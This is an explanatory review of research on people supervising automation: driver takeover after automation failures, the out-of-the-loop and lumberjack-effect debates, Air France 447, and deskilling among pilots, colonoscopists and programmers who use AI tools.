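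The same data suggest that the software and the radiologists make partly different mistakes. The software gave its top score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, in women whom radiologists had cleared at screening, and a lower score to 13 per cent of the cancers the radiologists caught. A top score alone would not have found these interval cancers, because some can't be seen on the earlier image and most women with a top score are healthy, but it would have prompted another look. MASAI can't show how much of its gain came from the scores and how much from the marks, since the radiologists in the AI group had both.

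Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used independent errors more directly. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, while the AI served as a third reader. If its risk score passed a fixed threshold, the case went to a consensus conference of radiologists, even when neither reader had flagged it. This did better than double reading alone. Because the radiologists didn't know the AI's result, it could not sway their first reading, and disagreements led to discussion instead of a choice between deferring to the AI and overruling it. The method required more labour than MASAI's because it kept both readers and added cases to the conference.

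These results come from conditions that many workplaces lack. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports the researchers' caution that MASAI took place in one country's programme, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Gommers said the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. England has since launched a larger trial, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

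## Taking back control after a failure

A person may notice a failure and rightly distrust the machine but still fail to regain control in time. A takeover is the return of control from automation to a person, either on request or on the person's own initiative. People can go wrong at any of the several steps it involves.

The driver whose lane-keeping car is following old markings towards a barrier first has to notice that something is wrong and return attention to the road. The driver then has to work out which markings are current, how far away the barrier is, and whether there is a car in the next lane. The driver also has to identify the automation's mode, that is, whether the car is still steering, controlling its speed, or doing neither. Then the driver must choose between steering and braking, act, and steady the car. These steps can overlap or happen out of order, as when a driver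 grabs the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

Experimenters usually measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first substantial steering or braking input. A driver must notice the warning to respond to it, but can easily respond without understanding the situation. A driver who swerves into another car after two seconds therefore records a better time than one who checks the mirror and brakes after four. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that a synthesis they both worked on covered how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

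### Takeover times on the road

If a driver has both hands on the wheel 3 seconds after a warning but needs another 7 to understand the situation and steady the car, the warning has to come 10 seconds before the car would reach a barrier. At 120 kilometres an hour, that is about 333 metres, compared with 100 metres for the first 3 seconds alone.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the synthesis that Martens and Zhang describe. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They were also quicker if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

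Urgency depends on the time budget, which is the time between the warning and the moment when the car would hit something. Drivers with a short budget respond quickly because they have to, while drivers with a long one can finish reading a sentence first. A slow average in an experiment with a long budget therefore doesn't show that drivers need that long, nor does a fast average in an emergency show that they had enough time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues want researchers to distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

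The effect of repetition suggests that experiments overestimate how ready drivers are to take over. Someone who has just had one simulated takeover expects another, but a driver on the road may go months before the first real failure.

Average times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Suppose that 90 drivers in 100 respond in 2.5 seconds and the other 10 take 8 seconds. The average is just over 3 seconds, but if drivers have 6 seconds before impact, the 10 slow ones crash before they respond. A redesign that saves the fast drivers half a second lowers the average to 2.6 seconds but prevents none of those crashes. If a redesign cuts the slow drivers' time to 5.5 seconds, the average falls only to 2.8 seconds, but all 10 at least begin to respond before impact. Martens and Zhang note that their synthesis used each study's mean, so some individuals may have taken much longer, and that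 collisions are outliers in the distribution of times.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of drivers' response times rise together, so a condition that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more. For example, if the standard deviation were always half the mean, a hand-held task that raised the mean from 3 to 4 seconds would raise the response time of a driver two standard deviations slower than average from 6 to 8 seconds. At 120 km/h, the average driver would travel an extra 33 metres before responding, and the slow driver an extra 67.

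*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) fitted statistical models to 753 takeovers in driving simulators and tested them on another 729, mostly from unrelated researchers. At level 3, drivers may do something else but must respond to the car's requests to take over. The models predicted takeover times and the probability of a crash well. The time budget, traffic density and repetition strongly affected drivers' performance, while their other activities, their age and the lane they were in explained little. This is compatible with the result for hand-held devices, because the delay from putting down a phone can be small compared with the difference between a short and a long time budget.

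*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a synthesis of 51 studies, estimates some of these effects. Takeover times were about 65 per cent shorter with alerts and about 15 per cent shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. Cutting a 3-second takeover by 15 per cent saves 0.45 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 15 metres. Drivers also responded sooner in heavier traffic, possibly because they were paying more attention. But heavier traffic also leaves fewer safe places to steer, so a faster response there is not necessarily safer.

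### Out of the loop

Takeover times mostly describe the first steps of taking back control. The out-of-the-loop problem also includes the later steps, since people who have been monitoring instead of controlling are worse at both detecting failures and recovering from them. Researchers usually explain this through situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver may see brake lights ahead, understand that a queue has blocked the lane and expect the van alongside to pull out, while a driver who has just looked up may have only seen the lights.

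In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the experiment that did most to establish this explanation. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, with support ranging from none to full automation by an expert system, software that applies stored rules to a problem. When the system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without it. They had perceived the relevant information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Understanding fell less among people who had kept a part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

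Navigation was the participants' only task, yet they still lost track of the problem. In the gauge experiment on complacency, by contrast, poor monitoring disappeared when people had nothing else to do. This suggests that complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem are at least partly different, and that a supervisor who looks at the display constantly may still understand it poorly. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, connects the loss to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have merely received. However, the navigation experiment studied decisions made in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how a professional handles a moving vehicle.

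Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains much, citing studies in which scores for it correlated only weakly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept against this criticism. A person can understand a situation perfectly and still respond badly, so a weak correlation doesn't make the concept meaningless. But it does make the scores a poor substitute for measuring the recovery itself.

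### When automation improves awareness

Automation can also help people understand what is happening around them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies comparing drivers with and without automation. One common test of situation awareness is to freeze a driving simulation, blank the screens and ask drivers what was around them. In one such study, drivers with adaptive cruise control scored 83 per cent and drivers without it scored 68 per cent. In a follow-up, the scores were 77 and 52 per cent. In a real military vehicle, 12 people told to spot as many objects as possible found 47 per cent while the vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39 per cent while they drove it themselves.

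In a simulator study, six participants who also had visual tasks to do noticed 63 per cent of the objects that suddenly appeared at the roadside when they drove with automation, and 77 per cent when they drove without it. De Winter and colleagues conclude that automation improves awareness when drivers are motivated or instructed to look for things, and reduces it when they do tasks unrelated to driving.

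The workload results suggest why automation can either increase or reduce drivers' attention to the road. Drivers rated their workload at about 44 out of 100 when driving manually, 39 with adaptive cruise control and 23 when the car also steered. When the car steered, they completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen as when driving manually. Automation frees up attention, and the driver decides whether to direct it to the road. Even a driver who does so is not fully prepared for a takeover, which also requires knowing what the automation is doing and controlling the car.

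In the studies with encouraging results, experimenters asked people to search, and the sessions were short enough for them to keep it up. These results show that drivers can use automation to become more aware, so the out-of-the-loop problem is not inevitable. They don't show how many drivers do this on their own once a commute has become routine. In one field test, drivers using adaptive cruise control were about three times as likely to do other tasks as drivers without it, but in another there was no difference.

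### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If people lose understanding when a machine does more of the work, recovery should get worse as the degree of automation rises. More automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Christopher Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors tested for it by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

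They measured the relationship in each experiment with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, and then averaged the values. A value of 1 means every increase in automation went with an increase in the other measure, −1 means every increase went with a decrease, and 0 means no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
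| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages were all in the expected direction, although the workload average was just short of statistical significance. The benefit in routine operation was the clearest result. Performance after a failure got worse as automation increased in five of the nine experiments that measured it.

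The average tau of −0.34 measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so it doesn't mean that people performed 34 per cent worse. A designer needs to know the size of the drop. Suppose that extra automation saves two minutes in each of 999 operations out of 1,000 and fails in the other one. It saves time overall unless the worse recovery adds more than about 2,000 minutes. A designer can't work out from the pooled analysis whether a particular system would save time overall.

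Its most useful suggestion is that the danger begins when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. For that change, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. If so, a designer could avoid much of the harm by letting the machine diagnose a fault while the person chooses what to do. The −0.90 figure is promising but not established, because only two of the six experiments that included this change measured performance after a return to manual control, and the same three researchers ran both.

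The evidence on situation awareness has another weakness. In some experiments, researchers had no direct measure of it, so they counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs that awareness had been lost. Using lost awareness to explain those errors is circular, because the errors were the evidence for it.

A later experiment that Wickens describes supports the idea of a boundary. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm, of the kind astronauts use, past hazards to a target. Some steered it unaided, some followed an orange line showing the best path, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After practice and six trials in which everything worked, the system received wrong coordinates on the seventh trial, and the line led into a table. The autopilot users had performed best until then, but they handled the failure worst. Those who followed the line by hand gained some of the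 benefit of automation, and their performance suffered little when the line was wrong. They had to act on the information themselves, which kept them involved in the movement.

### The nuclear control-room studies

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have spent years studying operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, and they doubt that these findings apply there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only 4 of the 18 pooled experiments tested anyone other than students, and those four gave little support to the trade-off. With more automation, commercial pilots did better in routine operation and military personnel did worse, while the other two studies found no relationship. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual control, so the pooled analysis contains almost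 no evidence about how automation affects recovery by professionals.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four simulator studies from their own field. In one study, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who were unfamiliar with the automation helped when something failed. The researchers expected many out-of-the-loop events. After the performance data were screened and specialists reviewed the candidates, 17 probable cases remained, but Jamieson and Skraaning examined them and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

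Another study, from 1998, tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, using records of what each automatic device had done. Different reasonable formulas gave different rankings, and almost any order could be justified. This is a serious problem for the theory, because nobody can test whether performance falls as automation rises without first agreeing which situation is more automated.

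The other two studies compared ways of carrying out written procedures, from manual to largely automatic. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how well participants handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. This study is weak evidence about control rooms because participants worked alone instead of in crews. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe the participants inconsistently, as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

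Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that licensed crews performed no worse during failures as automation increased, and that their workload did not change. Their situation awareness improved, although it had been predicted to decline.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections. The most important is that the automation, software that guided crews through the procedure, never failed. The fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve. To test the theory, the experimenters would have had to make the software stop working or recommend a wrong step.

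Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, and they review aviation events that a narrow definition would exclude. Their argument is reasonable for real accidents, where faulty sensors or equipment often keep automation from doing its job even though it is working as designed. But the procedure software in the control-room experiment kept giving correct help, so even under a broad definition, the experiment is not a good test of what happens when help is wrong or missing.

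Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured situation awareness. Operators answered a questionnaire about which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the questionnaire had detected differences in other simulator experiments. Those results show that it measures something, though not necessarily what an operator needs to know at the moment of failure. Operators also answered it after each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened.

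The third objection is that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. People can misjudge their own performance, but experienced operators may also sense a difficulty that one session doesn't reveal. The fourth is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

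Another objection is that the study had only eight crews. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation. A smaller loss could still matter in a nuclear plant, but it would probably have gone unnoticed. Every crew also met a stuck valve in each of its four scenarios, so only the first could have been much of a surprise.

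In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and still concluded that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking. That conclusion holds, but their result is too weak to show that the trade-off is absent. More automation often makes recovery worse for novices in simple tasks, but nobody has shown whether it does so for trained crews who have procedures, colleagues and years of experience with their plant.

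A decisive experiment would have trained crews work with reliable automation in a realistic simulator for a long time. The automation itself would then fail once, without warning, and the experimenters would measure routine performance, knowledge of the plant's current state and the quality of the recovery. The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. Each crew can have only one first failure and so contributes only one result, which means the experiment has to compare different crews. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80 per cent probability would take about 17 crews in each condition, and detecting half a standard deviation would take 64 in each, or 128 in all. Few countries have that many to spare, so the answer will probably have to come from several simulators running the same experiment, along with operating records that include the failures crews handled well.

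### Not knowing what the machine is doing

A person who understands the outside situation may still be wrong about the automation. Mode confusion occurs when someone misjudges which mode the automation is in, and so what it will do next. Suppose the driver at the roadworks taps the brake. In one car this might switch off only the automatic speed control, and in another the automatic steering as well. A driver who wrongly expects the steering to stay on may look for a gap in the traffic while the car drifts out of its lane.

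The University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019), which describes a research project on shared steering, notes that breakdowns in aviation and similar fields tend to occur at transitions and in unusual conditions. Operators are surprised when a system changes its level of automation, acts in a way they can't explain, or hands over control without enough notice. The pilots in the San Francisco accident, for example, assumed that the automatic throttle was still controlling their speed.

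Mode confusion can occur even when the automation is working as designed. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but an accident still follows. Mode confusion therefore differs from the failures in most of the experiments above, where the machine gave wrong guidance or stopped, and a test that only switches the automation off will miss it.

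### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain on a rest break. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the instruments began to give conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon afterwards. The flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

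One co-pilot announced almost immediately that he had the controls, an excellent response by the usual measure of takeover time. He then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Reliable airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never identified the stall or made the inputs needed to recover from it. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

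The information available was often ambiguous. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute but stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computer treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot could therefore have thought that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

The investigators concluded that the pilot's inputs had destabilised the aircraft, and that the crew had neither connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it nor recognised the stall. They found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They were less certain why the crew behaved as they did. The possible reasons they suggested included that the crew took the stall warnings for false alarms, that they thought the aircraft was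 flying too fast, and that a display of suggested manoeuvres encouraged them to keep the nose up.

The investigation of the crash supports the claim that the automation handed over control suddenly, with little explanation, in a situation the crew had not practised. The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended once the speeds became inconsistent, and it did not fly the aircraft into the stall. The investigation doesn't prove that automation makes pilots unable to fly, although people often cite the crash as proof of this. Wickens, for example, lists it among cases in which people could not cope when automation failed. The finding about training concerns a skill the co-pilots had not been taught, so it isn't evidence that automation had eroded a skill they once had. Other A330 and A340 crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so a handover of this kind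 is dangerous but doesn't make a crash inevitable.

The accident also shows why more time alone may not be enough. The crew noticed the disconnection at once and had several minutes before impact, far longer than any driver gets, but most of that time was of little use because they had not understood what the aircraft was doing.

### Earlier warnings and clearer displays

An earlier warning would still help drivers in many cases. It gives the slowest drivers a better chance of responding and leaves time for the steps after the first touch of the wheel. Sound and vibration are better than a dashboard light because a driver looking at a phone can notice them. A car could also warn early that a takeover may be coming, then follow with a definite request.

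But automation can warn only of problems it detects. If a car's map shows that its motorway section ends in two kilometres, the car can give a minute's notice. The car whose software misidentifies the old markings as the current ones gives no warning, because it detects no problem. The large benefit of alerts in the 51-study synthesis therefore applies only to failures that the system detects. Earlier warnings also rely on weaker evidence, so they produce more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. If a person can't respond in the time available, Bainbridge's recommendation of a reliable automatic response still applies. For a car, this would usually mean slowing down and stopping by itself.

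A clearer display is meant to help with the later steps. Wickens uses "transparency" for anything that shows people what the automation is doing and why, including the raw data it uses. He hopes transparency can reduce the effect of a failure without giving up the benefits of a high degree of automation, which he calls a possible "free lunch".

His evidence comes from experiments with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. Software recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and after several blocks without an error it sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's heights in a side view, which an ordinary radar screen does not. The first failure harmed performance much less among those with the display. The display also improved their situation awareness, and slightly improved their performance while the software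 was right.

This is one of the more promising results on recovery, since the participants knew the work and the failure was a surprise. But transparency, in the sense of explaining the machine, may not be what helped. The side view gave controllers information they had lacked and let them check for themselves whether a climb would cause a conflict. In the last two sections, people resisted wrong advice best when they had independent evidence, and explanations of the machine's reasoning had a poor record. The experiments also did not test what happens when a display used to assess the situation fails. Wickens acknowledges that the full comparison has not been done.

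A display that helps a controller with half a minute to think may not help a driver who has six seconds and no time to read an explanation. The driver needs to see immediately whether the car is steering and which line it is following. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that regulators consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle at which the wings meet the air. It would have shown the stall even while the stall warning was silent, though a frightened crew would still have had to look at it and believe it.

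## How unused skills are lost, and how some are never learned

A person who notices a failure, understands it and has time to respond must still be able to do the job. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill they once had because automation has removed their chance to practice it. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983, and people now worry about it in pilots, doctors and programmers.

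Two other problems look much like deskilling. Some people never learned the skill, either because nobody taught them, as with the Air France co-pilots and manual flying at high altitude, or because a machine did the work from their first day. Others still have the skill but do worse when an aid they expect is missing. For example, a driver who usually follows spoken directions may miss a familiar turning when the phone is off because they are waiting to be told. People who have lost a skill need practice and those who never learned it need teaching, but this driver may only need to realise that no directions are coming.

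Skill loss also depends on whether the skill is mostly manual, like keeping an aircraft steady on its approach, or cognitive, like knowing where the aircraft is and what has to happen next. An autopilot takes away practice at the manual skills, but pilots who follow what it is doing still get practice at the cognitive ones.

### What a study has to show

Testing people who use automation and finding that they perform badly without it doesn't establish deskilling, since they may always have performed badly. A researcher needs an earlier measurement of the same people or a comparable group who kept working by hand, and preferably both. Suppose that pilots who use an autopilot for a year fall from 80 to 70 points on a flying test, while similar pilots who fly by hand fall from 80 to 76, perhaps because the second test was harder. The effect of the automation is then

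(80 − 70) − (80 − 76) = 6 points

Without the second group, a researcher would blame the automation for all 10. Watching how people recover also helps, because someone who was only missing an aid should improve once they stop expecting it, while someone who has lost the skill should need practice.

Such studies are rare because, as de Winter and colleagues point out, one group would have to give up automation for a long time while the other kept using it. In 2022, they found many anecdotes but little experimental evidence. For instance, some users of Tesla's Autopilot said they felt uncomfortable or a little scared when they went back to an ordinary car. This discomfort may be a sign of lost skill, but people can also feel uneasy while driving well.

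### Tracking, procedures and the thinking behind them

The laboratory evidence on skills that people stop practising is much older. In 1958 Ammons and co-authors had 300 people practise keeping a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off target. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. Each returned after a day, a month, six months, a year or two years, and those who had been away longer did worse. Results redrawn by De Winter and colleagues show that people who had been away for one or two years started well below the level they had reached at the end of practice, but got back to it in about 15 minutes.

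A rusty pilot might easily recover a manual skill in fifteen minutes in a simulator and still not have it when it is needed in an emergency like that of Air France 447, which was over in less than five minutes. However, the model aeroplane was much simpler than an airliner, and nobody had practised for more than eight hours. A pilot with thousands of hours of hand-flying may well forget less.

People forget procedures faster than tracking skills, according to a 1987 review by Adams that de Winter and colleagues cite. A likely reason is that people can see what to correct while tracking. For example, a pilot who sees the nose drop knows to raise it, but has no such clue to a forgotten step in an engine restart procedure. A checklist provides the steps, but the crew must still recognise which checklist to use.

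Casner and co-authors (2014) found a similar contrast in 16 working airline pilots, whom they tested in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that accompanies hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. This suggests that attentive supervision can preserve some cognitive skill, though weaker pilots may also be more inclined to let their minds wander. The experiment had no earlier scores for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the pilots' difficulty came from lost skill.

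Two other studies compared pilots with different amounts of hand-flying. Ebbatson and co-authors (2010) found that pilots' very recent hand-flying was related to how they handled the controls. Practice may explain this, but pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often. In a simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), short-haul pilots had better manual control than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings a year. But the two groups flew aircraft of different weight classes, which may explain some of the difference. De Winter and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether a pilot with poor manual skills has forgotten them or had too little practice to begin with. The pilot studies are therefore consistent with deskilling but don't establish it.

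### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The study that did most to revive interest in skill loss followed doctors instead of pilots. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the examination.

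Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined past records from four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a trial at the centres, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the about three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

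All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In examinations done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

This design has the earlier measurement that the pilot studies lacked, but no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Patients brought forward from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find.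 The adjustment could not fully rule this out, because it only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

The results with the software switched on add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it, compared with 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI instead raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas even with the software, or the later patients had fewer of them.

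Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, fell the most, by 12.1 points, while the two that started at around 22 per cent fell less. A centre that has an unusually good few months by chance will usually do worse in the next few, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Even if the software was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average and still did hundreds of examinations without AI during the later period, so it would be surprising if they had lost the skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period. They use this argument to dismiss other trends over time, but it applies equally to a loss of skill. They suggest that doctors became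 less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. In an experiment they cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was marking the image. Doctors who kept this habit on days without AI would be like the driver waiting for directions.

The journal printed several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

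### Later studies of the same question

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that medical AI erodes doctors' skills, the Polish one. The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), appeared in June 2026. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

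| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was taken away, neither group did significantly worse than before they had it, and neither did significantly better once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

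This is reassuring but far from conclusive. The confidence intervals are consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much.

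The two studies can also both be right. In Poland, doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others, so they may have kept looking for its marks. In Norway, doctors no longer had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be expected if the doctors were missing an aid rather than losing a skill. But the studies also differed in their software, their patients and what they counted.

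A Japanese study by Okumura and co-authors followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because three years of ordinary experience could have offset a loss of skill. The research team also included developers of the software.

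*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them. Still, a detection rate can be a poor measure of skill because it counts a tiny adenoma and a large one equally. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same while the overall detection rate fell, although advanced adenomas were too rare to rule out a modest change.

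### Programmers who never learned

It is much easier to run experiments on failing to learn a skill than on losing one, because participants can start without the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the details in its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026).

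The 52 participants, most of them junior engineers, had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They received a short explanation of the ideas they would need, then built two features with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio. The experimenters had told them about the quiz beforehand but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

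Participants with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. People without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them unaided, and Anthropic suggests that this taught them to debug. If so, the assistant prevented errors that would have given people practice in debugging. This is a problem for oversight, because a programmer who reviews AI-written code must be able to tell when it is wrong and why.

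Results within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six patterns of use. The 12 people in three of these patterns relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz. Four of them gave the assistant the whole task and finished fastest. Another four began by asking a question or two but ended up having the assistant write all the code. The other four repeatedly asked it to find their bugs, which was slow and taught them little.

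Another 12 people followed patterns with average scores of 65 per cent or more, about the same as the group without AI. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Three asked for explanations along with the code, and two had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. The seven who asked only about concepts made many errors but fixed them on their own, and theirs was the second fastest of the six patterns.

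The random assignment supports the conclusion that access to the assistant reduced learning on average. It does not show that asking better questions would have helped any particular person, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. An experiment would have to assign people to a way of using the assistant to settle this. The quiz also came immediately after the task, and a programmer who scores badly that day may still learn the library over months of use. Anthropic expects tools that carry out whole programming tasks to affect learning more than this assistant did, but the trial did not test them.

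The same question is open in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected more adenomas while using AI. The paper's priority for future research is whether they do better or worse without AI after training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But they compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

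Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears away the critical thinking an overseer needs, and that people who learn with it may never acquire the expertise to step in. The programming trial supports the second claim. The evidence for the first is weaker than their wording suggests, because some of it, such as people's over-reliance on AI answers, concerns how people behave while using AI. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer uncritically may still be able to think critically when working alone.

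### Keeping skills in use

Regulators have mostly responded by encouraging practice. In 2017 the FAA issued a safety alert asking airlines to "permit and encourage manual flight operations" when conditions allow, including at least occasional departures or arrivals flown entirely by hand. This would reverse policies like that of the airline in the San Francisco accident, which discouraged hand-flying. But the alert is advisory, so airlines decide how far to follow it.

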